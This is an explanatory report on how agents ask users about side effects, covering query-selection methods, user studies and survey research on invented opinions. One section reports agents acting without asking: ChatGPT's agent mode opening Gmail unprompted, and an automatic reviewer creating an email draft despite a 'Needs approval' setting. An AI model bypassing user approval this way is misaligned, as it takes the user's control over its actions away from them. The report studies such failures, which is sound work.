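# Can nonexpert users understand an agent's questions about side effects?

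## Why agents ask about side effects, and what an answer requires

In research on artificial agents, a side effect is a change an agent causes in its surroundings that is not part of the task its user gave it. The agent may be a household robot or a program that works through someone's files and email. A robot that cleans floors also opens doors, shifts furniture and startles pets, and its user will mind some of these changes and not others. If the agent has no information about which ones the user minds, it can ask the user a side-effect question before acting. The user is usually a nonexpert user, someone who gives an agent tasks without training in how the agent or its tools work.

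A user can answer an agent's question honestly and still give an answer the agent should not act on, because the user did not think of the side effect that mattered. Suppose a cleaning robot asks, "May I leave the hall door open?" The user thinks of the draught, decides it does not matter and says yes, but forgets about the cat, which escapes into the street. Or suppose a software agent told to free up storage asks to delete old files from a shared folder. The user thinks of some abandoned drafts and agrees, and a colleague loses the only copy of a contract.

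*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) defines the subject more narrowly, as negative side effects, which are undesired and unmodeled effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. An agent asks about side effects because it often cannot tell in advance which ones are undesired. An effect is unmodeled if the agent's internal description of the world leaves it out. The paper's example is a robot that pushes a box across a room and has no information about what this does to the rug. The robot will not ask about the rug because its model does not include that effect, so asking helps only with changes that the agent can represent and is unsure about.

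### Why nobody lists every change in advance

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, doubt that anyone will tell the agent beforehand everything that it may and may not change, because users lack the "time, patience, or foresight." More time would help users finish a long list, but they would still leave out the cat if they never connected it with cleaning. Users may also wrongly assume the agent has common sense about how cats behave or what vases are worth. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, add that people leave some details out on purpose because they think the details are irrelevant or the robot already knows them.

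People therefore leave much of an ordinary request unstated. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* gives one version of what a person may mean: "perform task X but avoid side effects to the extent possible." Even this instruction does not specify which changes count as side effects, or how much effort the agent should put into avoiding them.

The manufacturer is in no better position to write the list. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that agents operate in varied settings and that tolerance for a side effect differs from user to user. Tolerance also depends on how much time and effort it takes to avoid the effect. If a robot needs ten times as long to push its box around the rug, the owner may prefer a little dirt. An owner writing rules on the first day does not know how much longer the robot will take.

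An agent without a list could leave alone everything it has no permission to change. Zhang and colleagues treat this as the safe default, but note that the agent may then have no way to do the task, or only a way that the user finds needlessly slow. They also reject asking about every uncertain change, which they call "unbearably tedious". In their formal model, the agent looks for the few questions whose answers could most improve its plan. Agents can also get help from people in ways other than asking questions. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a robot that chooses when to request help and in what format. It saves the formats that demand the most of the user for situations where it can learn the most from them.

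### Who holds the missing fact

The best way to phrase a question depends on who has the information. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, boxes stand in a robot's way, and any of them might contain something fragile. The user knows what is in each box and the agent does not, so a short question such as "Can I move box b1 away?" is enough if the user can tell which box it means. For a householder, "the box beside the radiator" would be clearer than "b1". Zhang and colleagues state in their 2020 paper that such questions assume the human understands the features the robot asks about. A feature is one aspect of the surroundings that can change, such as the position of a box or the state of a carpet. The assumption is reasonable for boxes and carpets.

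In the shared folder example, the agent has the relevant knowledge instead of the user. The agent can list the files its command would remove, when someone last opened them, who created them and whether anyone could recover them. The user is told only that the files are "old". The question "May I delete the old files?" therefore requires the user to judge facts that only the agent has, so the agent has to provide them first. It might explain that the command will permanently remove 200 files, that other people created 40 of them, and that no backup exists. The assumption about features matters here because a nonexpert may not know what the command changes at all.

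Sometimes neither the agent nor the user knows whether a colleague still needs one of the old files. The user's yes is then a guess, and more detail about the command will not improve it. The agent would do better to ask for permission to find out, say by writing to the colleague, or to propose a reversible step, such as moving the files to an archive for a month. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that users can generally estimate how likely a side effect is by watching the agent work and seeing what happens. This works for a robot that splashes the skirting board, but not for a permanent deletion, because the user would see the harm only after the files were gone.

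In the hall door case, as in the box case, the user knows something the robot does not, here about the cat. The question about the box directs the user to the object whose contents matter, but the robot cannot mention the cat when it asks about the door, because it has no record of one. The user has to remember the cat and connect it to the door unaided. The robot could make this easier by asking a more open question: "The hall door will be open for about 20 minutes. Is there anyone or anything that should not get through it?"

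### From question to usable answer

Between the question and an answer worth acting on, the user has five things to do.

| Step | The hall door | The shared folder |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hear the robot over the television | See a request, and not one more window to close |
| Understand | Grasp that "open" means until the robot finishes, even if the user goes out | Grasp that "delete" means for everyone who uses the folder |
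| Foresee consequences | Think of the cat and the street | Think of the colleague and the contract |
| Judge | Weigh the cat's safety against a cleaner hall | Weigh other people's files against free storage |
| Answer | Say no, or "yes, once the cat is in the bedroom" | Find a reply that fits, when the only buttons may be "Allow" and "Deny" |

The list is a way to sort failures, not a tested account of how people decide. Some users will judge before they read. Sorting the failures matters because the agent receives the same answer whichever step went wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a yes lets the agent change the feature freely, and the promise of safety depends on that answer being right. The agent can't tell from the answer whether a user forgot about their cat or doesn't have one. A mistaken approval is a yes to a change that the user would have refused if they had understood it.

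Approval is the user saying yes, regardless of their reasons or understanding. Comprehension is what the user can correctly say about the change and its consequences when tested, which may differ from how well they feel they understand. Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives voluntarily, understanding what they are permitting.

### What people say they want

Researchers have asked people how they feel about side effects and whether they would help to prevent them. *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) summarises a survey with 183 valid responses on each of two products, a floor-cleaning robot and a self-driving car. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) reports a user study with 180 valid responses on each of two very similar products. Both papers describe recruiting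 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and continuing with 300 of them. They probably describe one round of data collection, so they should not be counted as two independent findings.

The 500 recruits first answered questions about their familiarity with AI and their English. The researchers then invited 300 people over 30, because earlier work suggested that this group is less likely to game a paid survey. They discarded incomplete responses and any that took less than a minute. Participants read about a robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor, and about a car that drives fast through potholes or brakes hard at stop signs.

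Saisubramanian and Zilberstein report that 77% of respondents would tolerate the wet wall and 88% the bumpy ride, but only 57% the hard braking. On a scale from 1 to 5, average tolerance was 3.1 for the robot and 3.2 for the car. About half said that the side effects would not affect their trust in the system. Another 34% for the robot and 43% for the car said that their trust might decline if the problem did not lessen over time.

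People also said they would help. The study mainly asked about reshaping the environment, or making small changes to the surroundings so that the agent does less harm. About 74% would put up a protective sheet for the robot, and 64% of those would buy it for $10 if the manufacturer did not provide it. For the car, 92.5% would install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the speed, and 62% of those would pay $50 for it. According to Saisubramanian, participants were also willing to give the system feedback and generally accepted somewhat less efficient behaviour, such as a longer route, if it avoided the side effect.

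These results give an agent some reason to ask. Tolerance varied between people and fell as the side effect became more severe, so no single default would suit everyone. But the researchers told participants what the side effect was. Nobody had to work out that a cleaning robot might wet a wall, and a wet wall is easy to understand. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein say that they chose scenarios accessible to people from diverse backgrounds to get reliable answers about attitudes. That was sensible for their purpose, but it meant that participants started at the fourth step, judging, with the first three done for them. The survey is early evidence that people are willing to answer, but it did not test comprehension, so it leaves open whether their answers would be good.

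### How agents asked for permission in 2026

Software agents already ask many people questions like the one about the shared folder. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions for language-model agents. They also tried five commercial products in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes, and Codex. They examined what the interfaces offered and how the agents then behaved, but not whether users understood the prompts.

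Twelve of the 21 research proposals are designed to reduce the user's work. Six of those let people write their rules in ordinary language, five predict the rules from context without the user stating any, and one extrapolates from a few past decisions. Only three of the 21 rely on the user to decide whether an action is allowed when it comes up.

Four of the five commercial products, by contrast, showed users frequent approval prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance. The exception was ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser. They could not set any permissions there, and the agent opened Gmail without asking, although chat mode required permission for the same step.

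The Claude chatbot let users set a standing rule, a decision made in advance for a whole class of actions, with the options "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without prompting the user. Michael and Roesner attribute this to an automatic reviewer, a language model that approves some actions in the user's place. The only way they found to switch it off was to block the tool. Codex also had an automatic reviewer, but it was a visible setting that was off by default. A user who sees no prompt under "Needs approval" could easily conclude that the agent has done nothing that needed approval.

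Claude Cowork, which works on files on the user's own computer, comes closest to the shared folder case. Once a user had given it permission to delete files in a folder, Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw that permission within the app. A new session started without the permission, but the old session stayed in the history and still had the permission when reopened. The permission covered the whole folder, though the user may have meant to allow the deletion of only a few old drafts.

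## How an agent chooses which side effects to ask about

An agent can ask about one change at a time instead of asking for permission over a whole folder or house. It then has to choose which changes to ask about, because a robot crossing a furnished room might disturb dozens of objects. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues published a method for making this choice, and they extended it in 2020.

### Free, locked and unknown features

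The method divides the features of the environment into three groups. The agent knows it may change free features, such as its own position, and must not change locked features, such as a vase the user has warned it about. All other features are unknown. The user's list has only free and locked features, so the model assumes that the user already has a view on every feature the agent might ask about.

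The agent treats unknown features as locked. It uses linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution within fixed limits, to compute the best plan that never changes a locked or unknown feature, even temporarily. If the user says an unknown feature may change, it becomes free; otherwise it becomes locked. An agent that picks a poor question may have to follow a slow plan, but it still won't change anything without permission.

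In the 2018 example, a robot has to turn off a switch in the far corner of a building. The quickest of its four routes crosses a clean carpet. On the next two, the robot goes through an open door, pushes a box aside (box 1 on one route, box 2 on the other) and opens a second door. On the slowest, it walks around all the boxes and opens the second door. There are also a third box and a third door elsewhere. Nobody has told the robot whether it may dirty the carpet, move boxes or open doors.

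### Finding the features worth asking about

The robot first works out which answers could affect its plan. It starts by assuming the user would allow everything, finds the best plan, and notes which unknown features that plan would change. Then it assumes those features are locked and plans again.

| Features assumed locked | Best remaining plan | New features found |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cross the carpet | Carpet |
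| Carpet | Move box 1, open door 2 | Box 1, door 2 |
| Carpet, box 1 | Move box 2, open door 2 | Box 2 |
| Carpet, box 1, box 2 | Walk around the boxes, open door 2 | None |

The search ends when the robot has covered every combination of the features on its list and found no new features. Four features have 16 combinations, but a shortcut lets the robot skip 11 because it already knows the best plan for those. The robot never asks about box 3 or door 3, which don't appear in the table, because it would have no reason to touch them whatever the user said about them.

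Zhang and colleagues call the remaining four features "relevant". In the worst case, the work doubles with each additional relevant feature, but their simulations often had far fewer relevant features than unknown ones.

### Choosing a single question

The 2018 method assumes the robot already has a safe plan, perhaps a slow one, and can interrupt the user once to ask about a fixed number of features, *k*. The user answers for each feature separately. In an example from Zhang and colleagues' slides, the robot asks, "Is it okay if I move Box 1 or Box 2?" and the user allows box 1 but not box 2. A real user might just say "yes", and the robot would not know which box they meant.

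To choose the *k* features, the robot compares questions by their worst cases. Let *Q* be the set of features it asks about and *C* the set of features that the user would in fact allow it to change. After the answer, the robot may change only what it was already free to change and the features that are in both *Q* and *C*. Write *u*(*Q*, *C*) for the value of the best plan it can then follow. If a different question *Q′* would have led to a better plan, the robot's regret is the difference between the two values. The maximum regret of *Q* is the largest such difference that any *Q′* and any *C* could produce:

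MR(*Q*) = max over *Q′* and *C* of [ *u*(*Q′*, *C*) − *u*(*Q*, *C*) ]

The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret:

*Q*\* = the *Q* that minimises MR(*Q*)

For each question, the robot works out the most it could lose by asking that question instead of another. It then picks the question for which this loss is smallest, called the minimax-regret question. The robot does not need to estimate how likely the user is to say yes.

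The slides include a case with three carpets in which one two-carpet question has a maximum regret of 10 and another has a maximum regret of 1. A layout with four routes produces those figures. The best route crosses carpets 1 and 2 and has no penalty. Crossing carpet 1 and stepping around carpet 2 has a penalty of 1, a separate route over carpet 3 has a penalty of 10, and a route that avoids all carpets has a penalty of 20. If the robot asks about carpets 1 and 3, its maximum regret is 1, the penalty for stepping around carpet 2. Asking about carpets 1 and 2 may seem more natural because the best route crosses both, but its maximum regret is 10. This happens when the user forbids carpet 1 and would have allowed carpet 3, so the robot takes the route with a penalty of 20 when it could have taken the one with a penalty of 10.

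Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms, each a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets. It always found the minimax-regret question and took much less computing time than checking every possible question. A simpler method, which kept adding whichever features an adversary would exploit next, did worse as *k* grew. The benefit of choosing carefully was largest when the robot could ask about only a few of many relevant features.

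The paper also considers conditional permissions, such as letting the robot open a door as long as it closes the door afterwards. With the simpler method, the robot then uses both of its questions on the door, asking whether it may leave the door open and whether it may open it at all. With the minimax-regret method, it asks whether it may open the door at all and whether it may dirty the carpet. It skips the question about leaving the door open because closing a door takes only one extra step, so an answer about the carpet is more useful.

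### Asking until a safe plan turns up

The robot often starts without a plan it knows to be safe. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues let it ask about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or can show that none exists, in which case it tells the user that it cannot do the task safely. The robot tries to keep the expected number of questions low, which requires an estimate of how likely each unknown feature is to be free to change.

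In the paper's example, two routes lead to a switch. Both routes change one shared feature, and each also changes a feature of its own. The shared feature could be a door that the robot must open, and the other two could be a left rug and a right rug, one on each route. The door has a 0.5 chance of being free, and each rug has a 0.6 chance.

The best order starts with the door. Half the time the user says no, which rules out both routes, and the robot stops after one question. Otherwise it asks about the left rug. If the answer is yes, it has a safe route after two questions. If not, it asks about the right rug, and the third answer settles the matter. The expected number of questions is:

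0.5 × 1 + (0.5 × 0.6) × 2 + (0.5 × 0.4) × 3 = 1.7

A simple heuristic is to take the route most likely to be safe and ask about its most promising feature, which here means starting with a rug. If the left rug is free, the robot asks about the door and is done after two questions. If the left rug is locked, it asks about the right rug, and stops there if that is locked too. If the right rug is free, it still has to ask about the door. The expected number is:

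0.6 × 2 + (0.4 × 0.4) × 2 + (0.4 × 0.6) × 3 = 2.24

It is better to ask about the door first because a no ends the search and a yes helps both routes. To find such questions without comparing every possible order, the robot keeps two lists. One contains the routes, and the robot can give up once every route includes a locked feature. The other contains the blocking sets, which are the smallest sets of features that would block all routes if locked. Here they are the door alone and both rugs together. The robot can go ahead once it finds a free feature in each blocking set. A feature's score is its chance of being free times the share of blocking sets it would clear, plus its chance of being locked times the share of routes it would close. The door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, and each rug scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5.

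This score can mislead when a safe route is unlikely. If the door has a 0.9 chance of being free and each rug only 0.1, the robot still asks about the door first and averages 2.71 questions. A second heuristic also estimates the chance that any safe route exists. With it, the robot asks about the rugs first, because two refusals would end the search, and averages 2.09 questions. In simulated rooms with 10 to 14 carpets, both heuristics came close to the fewest questions possible. Finding the exact optimum with 14 carpets took about 41 seconds per question, a long wait for a user.

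### What the method assumes about the user

The method assumes that the user understands the features the robot names and answers correctly, so a yes always means the feature is free. It also assumes that one answer gives the robot no information about other features, so permission to move box 1 does not make permission to move box 2 any more likely. Zhang and colleagues say future work could relax this last assumption, and their 2018 paper suggests that a robot could ask about a single box if it knew that the same rule applied to all of them.

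If the third assumption is wrong, the robot mostly asks unnecessary questions, but if the second is wrong, it could do something the user would have refused.

### What happens if one locked feature in five gets a yes

The following calculation is this report's own. It uses the door and the two rugs, with the same chances and the best question order. It assumes that the user always says yes to a free feature and mistakenly says yes to a locked feature 20% of the time, with each mistake independent of the others. The 20% is an illustration, not a measured rate. Later sections cover how often people actually approve things they should not.

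| Quantity | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes to the door | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Chance of a yes to a given rug | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Chance of a yes to at least one rug | 1 − 0.32 × 0.32 | 0.8976 |
| Robot acts | 0.60 × 0.8976 | 0.5386 |
| Chance that the robot gets a yes to a rug and that rug is free | 0.6 + 0.32 × 0.6 | 0.792 |
| Robot acts safely | 0.5 × 0.792 | 0.3960 |
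| Robot acts unsafely | 0.5386 − 0.3960 | 0.1426 |
| Unsafe share of the runs in which it acts | 0.1426 ÷ 0.5386 | 0.2647 |

The robot acts unsafely in about 14% of all runs, or about 26% of the runs in which it acts. With correct answers, it would act in 42% of runs, always safely. Mistaken approvals make it act more often but complete the task safely slightly less often, in just under 40% of runs. Safe completions drop because a mistaken yes to the left rug stops the robot from asking about the right rug, which might have been free.

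Most of the harm occurs when the user wrongly approves the door. This happens in 10% of runs, and the robot then goes ahead in about 9% of all runs, which accounts for 9 of the 14 percentage points. The question about the door is the most useful one to ask first, but a mistake on it also does the most damage. Asking about the rugs first would not reduce the harm, because the robot would still need the same combination of yeses before it acted and would choose the same route. The best order saves the user about half a question on average but does not make the robot safer.

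A robot could allow for such mistakes by treating a yes as evidence instead of proof. After a yes to the door and a yes to one rug, the chance that both are really free is (0.5 ÷ 0.60) × (0.6 ÷ 0.68), or about 74%. A robot that required 95% certainty would have to find out more before acting. Repeating the question might not help much, since a user who forgot about the cat the first time will probably forget again.

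A mistaken no is less serious. The robot leaves a free feature alone, and the user gets a slower plan or no result.

### Why the fewest questions may not be the easiest

The 2020 method gives every question the same weight, however hard it is to answer. Suppose the door question takes more thought than the rug questions, because the user has to remember who else is at home. If it takes *x* times as much effort as a rug question, the expected effort is *x* + 0.7 when the robot starts with the door and 0.84*x* + 1.4 when it starts with a rug. In this example, starting with a rug takes less effort only if *x* is more than about 4.4. Differences of that size are quite possible. "May I dirty this rug?" takes a moment to answer, while "May I change who can open this folder?" could take a nonexpert several minutes.

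Questions can also be hard to answer because they are chosen for efficiency. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that wants to learn how fast it should move, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. The question that eliminates the most possibilities splits the range in half, so the robot asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a difference hardly anyone could see. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that, by the measure one popular method uses to choose questions, a choice between two identical options gets the best possible score.

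Their alternative is to maximise information gain, which they write as the difference between two kinds of uncertainty:

information gain = the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the user's own uncertainty when answering

Suppose the robot considers each of two answers equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the options look the same to the user, the user's choice is random, which is also one bit of uncertainty, and subtracting it leaves a gain of zero. If the user would clearly prefer one option, whichever it is, there is no randomness to subtract and the robot gains the full bit. The method can also subtract a penalty for each question, such as for the time it takes to answer, and the robot stops asking when no remaining question's gain exceeds its penalty.

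### Easier questions tested on people

Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people who watched simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 people who worked with a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by the older method and half by information gain. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also said less often that they could not tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from the information-gain questions.

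The study gives good evidence that avoiding near-identical options helps both the user and the robot. But "easy" here means that the user can choose with confidence, and a confident user can still make the mistakes that matter most for side effects. For example, a user who has forgotten about the cat finds the question about the hall door very easy. The method's model of how people choose assumes that they make noisy choices between outcomes they have seen, so it doesn't account for consequences they never thought of.

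*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) describes a robot that is told "bring me a book", sees several books and has to ask which one. It asks about the attribute that best separates the candidates, such as colour or size. If several attributes separate them equally well, it uses the one that people remember most easily. To rank the attributes, the researchers had 1,200 people look at a picture of an object, close it and rate which attributes were most memorable and useful. Printed text came first for books and drinks, colour for cups and bins, and shape for stuffed animals. Size came last for every kind of object. This suggests that a robot asking about a side effect should say "the red box" rather than "the larger box".

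In a test with crowdsourced participants, mostly in Japan, participants' answers to the new method's questions led to the right object 88.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% when a vision-language model (an AI model that works with images and text) wrote its own question and 73.7% when the model had to choose a single attribute to ask about. Participants also ranked the new questions as the easiest to answer. The comparison does not show how much the memory ranking contributed, because the new method also used a fixed list of attributes and calculated which one separated the objects best, and the researchers did not test those two parts without the memory ranking. They also chose scenes in which one well-chosen attribute was enough to identify the object.

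Another way to account for effort is to measure how long people take to answer. *Beyond Labels* (2026) describes a method that picks questions by how much information they yield per unit of the user's time. Its estimates of response time come from crowdsourced experiments in which people sorted words by how positive or negative they were. Response times still varied a lot from one trial to the next. For side effects, a rule based on time alone would also favor questions that users tend to approve without reading, because those get the fastest answers.

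### Effort and wrong answers in simulations

In several methods from 2026, the agent decides whether to ask by comparing the value of an answer with the effort it requires from the user. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), the agent imagines several things the user might want and simulates the user's reply for each. It then estimates how much better it would do with the reply, and asks only if that improvement outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering the question. On household tasks, the agent satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, while a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The agent also did slightly better than one that always asked. Language models played the users throughout.

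With this method, the agent may also decide to act first and let the user correct the result. This spares the user a question and is sensible if the worst outcome is a badly laid table, but it would be a mistake if the agent might delete a file with no backup. The agent therefore needs a realistic idea of which actions the user can still correct. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule that takes into account the stakes of each decision. The rule's advantage over the best hand-tuned alternatives was largest when questions were a heavy burden on the user.

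*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) turns this idea into a test for agents. An agent gets a request and incomplete records, and an "operator" has the missing facts. A solver calculates how much worse the agent's plan would be without each fact, so a question's score does not depend on anyone's opinion of it. As in Zhang, Durfee and Singh's model, a question is worth asking if the answer would improve the plan. Unlike the operator, a householder may not have the relevant facts to hand, such as where the cat is.

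*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) accounts for unreliable answers. It studies a simulated robot arm that has failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. The right repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong repair followed by the right one carries a penalty of 11, and asking a question adds 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right 40% of the time, its expected penalty is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. The two options break even when its diagnosis is right about 59% of the time.

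Wrong answers quickly reduce the value of asking. By the same formula, if the person answers wrongly 20% of the time and correctly only 65% of the time, the expected cost of asking rises from 5.4 to 6.9 (this report's calculation). The 40% robot then gains almost nothing by asking.

Pathak and Krishna simulated the user with a script, which normally named the cause in the same words as the robot's list of options. When they rephrased the answers in more ordinary language, two of the four models they tested did much worse, falling from 79% to 54% correct and from 77% to 48%. One model treated "only half of it is visible" as meaning that the user had given the wrong name for the object. So even a user who fully understands the situation can cause a wrong action by describing it in ordinary language.

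The models were also poor at deciding when to ask. Pathak and Krishna told six open models how much a question would cost and varied that cost tenfold, but none adjusted its behaviour properly. Some asked every time, whatever the cost. The models were small (7 to 16 billion parameters), so the best models of 2026 may well do better. Still, the result is a reason to build the rule for asking into the system rather than leave it to the model's judgment.

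In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, the robot chooses the format of its questions partly based on how likely the user is to reply. In simulation, the robot learned slowly from simple approval questions and faster from corrections, but corrections required the user to watch constantly and step in. The method assumes that feedback is accurate, but one format can produce errors even when that assumption holds. When the robot asks which of two actions is safer and both are unsafe, the simulated user picks one at random, and the robot records that action as acceptable. A "neither" option would prevent this error.

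### What users infer from the robot's questions

A question also affects what the user thinks the robot has already learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most efficient question might compare a low path that ends with the dishes stacked and a high path that leaves them unstacked. The question is meant only to teach the robot about height, but the user sees the unstacked dishes and concludes that the robot has not learned to stack them.

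Their method therefore scores each question with a weighted sum of two measures. The first is information gain, as in Bıyık and colleagues' work. The second is how accurately the question would show the user what the robot has and has not learned. The method estimates this with a model in which people assume that the robot is unsure about whatever differs between the options and sure about whatever stays the same.

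Habibian and colleagues first checked whether people draw such conclusions. Fifty online participants watched videos of a robot's questions and correctly identified which of three preferences it was still unsure about. A second group of 50 did equally well when each question conveyed several preferences at once. Ten people then taught a robot arm three tasks in person. They found the combined questions easier to answer and more revealing than purely efficient ones, but saw no significant difference in how well the robot had learned. With ten more people, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. Participants noticed this when the robot asked combined questions, but when it asked purely efficient ones, they were unsure about everything, including the preferences it had learned.

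These groups were small, and the robot asked about preferences, not about permission for side effects. But if people treat whatever a question leaves out as settled, as the finding suggests, a user asked only about the carpet may assume that the robot has already accounted for the open door and the cat. That assumption was usually correct in Habibian and colleagues' experiments, because the robot left out what it had already learned. It could be wrong with a robot that uses Zhang, Durfee and Singh's method, which leaves out anything that would not affect the robot's plan and anything missing from its model of the house.

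## Whether people can judge a change they never considered

Zhang, Durfee and Singh's method relies on the user already having a view on every feature. A user who has never thought about the hall door standing open for 20 minutes may not have one. The user still answers the agent's question, but puts the answer together on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

The cat's owner and the user of a shared document can both be in this position, for different reasons. The cat's owner has a firm view about the cat's safety but hasn't connected it with the door. If the robot mentioned animals, she would answer at once, and would probably give the same answer next week. But when a software agent asks someone whether it may let colleagues see the edit history of a shared document, that person may have no view about edit histories at all, so a reminder won't help. They have to form a view while the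 agent waits, and how the agent asks can affect that view.

### Stored or constructed preferences

Many researchers who study value and choice assume that people already have preferences before anyone asks about them. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1980) call this assumption "an article of faith" in *Knowing What You Want*. On this view, people may not have put their opinions into words or numbers, but careful questioning can draw those opinions out without influencing them.

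Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argues the opposite, that people often construct a preference as they answer. He quotes a joke about three baseball umpires and sides with the one who says that pitches are nothing until he calls them.

If people retrieve a stored preference, two equivalent ways of asking for it should give the same ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, using pairs of bets such as this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

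| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11/12, for 12 chips | 1/12, for 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12, for 79 chips | 10/12, for 5 chips | +9 chips |

Players first chose which of two bets they would rather play, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, so people start from the long shot's 79 chips and don't adjust far enough for the poor odds.

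The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments meant to discredit these reversals, adding incentives and controlling for 13 possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later attributed about 90% of them to a mismatch between choosing and pricing, and only 10% to circular preferences.

Other evidence supports stable preferences. Two teams eventually eliminated the preference reversals in experimental markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Slovic limits the constructive view to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Most householders have dealt with dirt on a carpet many times, so an owner who says "not on the carpet" is probably reporting a settled view. A person deciding who may read an edit history has had no such practice, and may never get it if the consequences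 appear months later in an email to someone else.

People also don't always favor their own earlier answers about household robots. In *Influence of Time and Risk on Response Acceptability*, Partovi and Zukerman (2019) showed 40 people speech-recognition transcripts, often containing errors, of requests to a robot such as "get the flower on the table". For each request, participants chose whether to act, confirm the object, offer a choice of objects or ask the speaker to rephrase. Between 18 months and two years later, 34 of them rated several responses to the same requests. They did not rate their own earlier choices highly, and liked them about as much as those made by one of the researchers or by a simple computer program.

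The participants' preferences may have changed, or several responses may have been good enough all along. The method of asking may also have mattered. When participants chose a response, they picked "confirm" twice as often if a mistake would be serious (17.8% of the time, compared with 8.9%). When they rated responses, the seriousness of a mistake made no difference to how much they liked confirming. The study was small and concerned how a robot should handle an unclear request, so it provides little direct evidence about side effects. Still, it gives some reason to let standing rules expire, or at least to check them now and then.

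### Opinions about laws that do not exist

Survey researchers can measure how often people answer without having a view by asking about something that nobody could have a view on. In the United States around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about two real bills so obscure that hardly anyone could have heard of them. In both cases, about a third of respondents took a side.

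Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, repeated the test in Britain in 2006. Interviewers told people that Parliament was considering a Monetary Control Bill or an Agricultural Trade Bill, both invented, and asked how strongly they supported or opposed it. Of those asked, 15% took a side on the monetary bill and 11% on the agricultural one. These shares are well below the third who did so in the American test, but the British survey also offered "neither support nor oppose", which roughly another fifth to a quarter of people chose. Sturgis and Smith suspect that many of them did so to avoid admitting that they had never heard of the bill.

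The people who took sides were not answering at random. Supporters of the monetary bill outnumbered opponents two to one. Labour voters were more likely than others to back the agricultural bill, perhaps because they took it to be about aid and debt in poor countries. Sturgis and Smith conclude that people work out what the question probably means and then give their real opinion about that meaning.

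A nonexpert user can easily do the same with a software agent. Suppose the agent asks, "May I rebuild the index?" The user pictures the list at the back of a book, sees no harm in tidying it and says yes. The opinion is sincere, but it is about the wrong kind of index, and the agent records it as permission to take the search system offline for an hour.

A ready answer isn't a sign of knowledge either. In the British survey, people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to take a side on both bills. On the agricultural bill, the odds of taking a side rose by about 150% with each step up the interest scale. People who did well on a short political quiz were less likely to take a side, though that effect was weaker. An agent that saves its technical questions for users who say they are keen on technology could therefore get more invented answers.

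People who don't recognise an issue also look for hints about which side to take. Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* describes a YouGov poll that reused the imaginary act. With no hint, 12% of Labour voters supported repeal and 11% opposed it. When told that some Conservative politicians wanted repeal, 24% opposed it. When told that some Labour politicians wanted it, only 4% opposed it and 19% supported it. The groups were small, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, a user who doesn't understand a request may well decide based on who is asking, and approve it because they trust the company that made the agent.

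In the American studies, explicitly offering a "no opinion" option before the question cut the share of invented opinions from about a third to about a tenth. Some survey researchers still advise against the option. According to *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024), the conventional view since 2002 has been that "don't know" mainly lets people avoid the work of forming an opinion. That view rests on experiments by Jon Krosnick and colleagues, who found that the option appealed most to people with less education and to those who put little effort into the survey. They also found that leaving it out did not make answers less consistent over time. The 2024 paper argues for reassessing this view.

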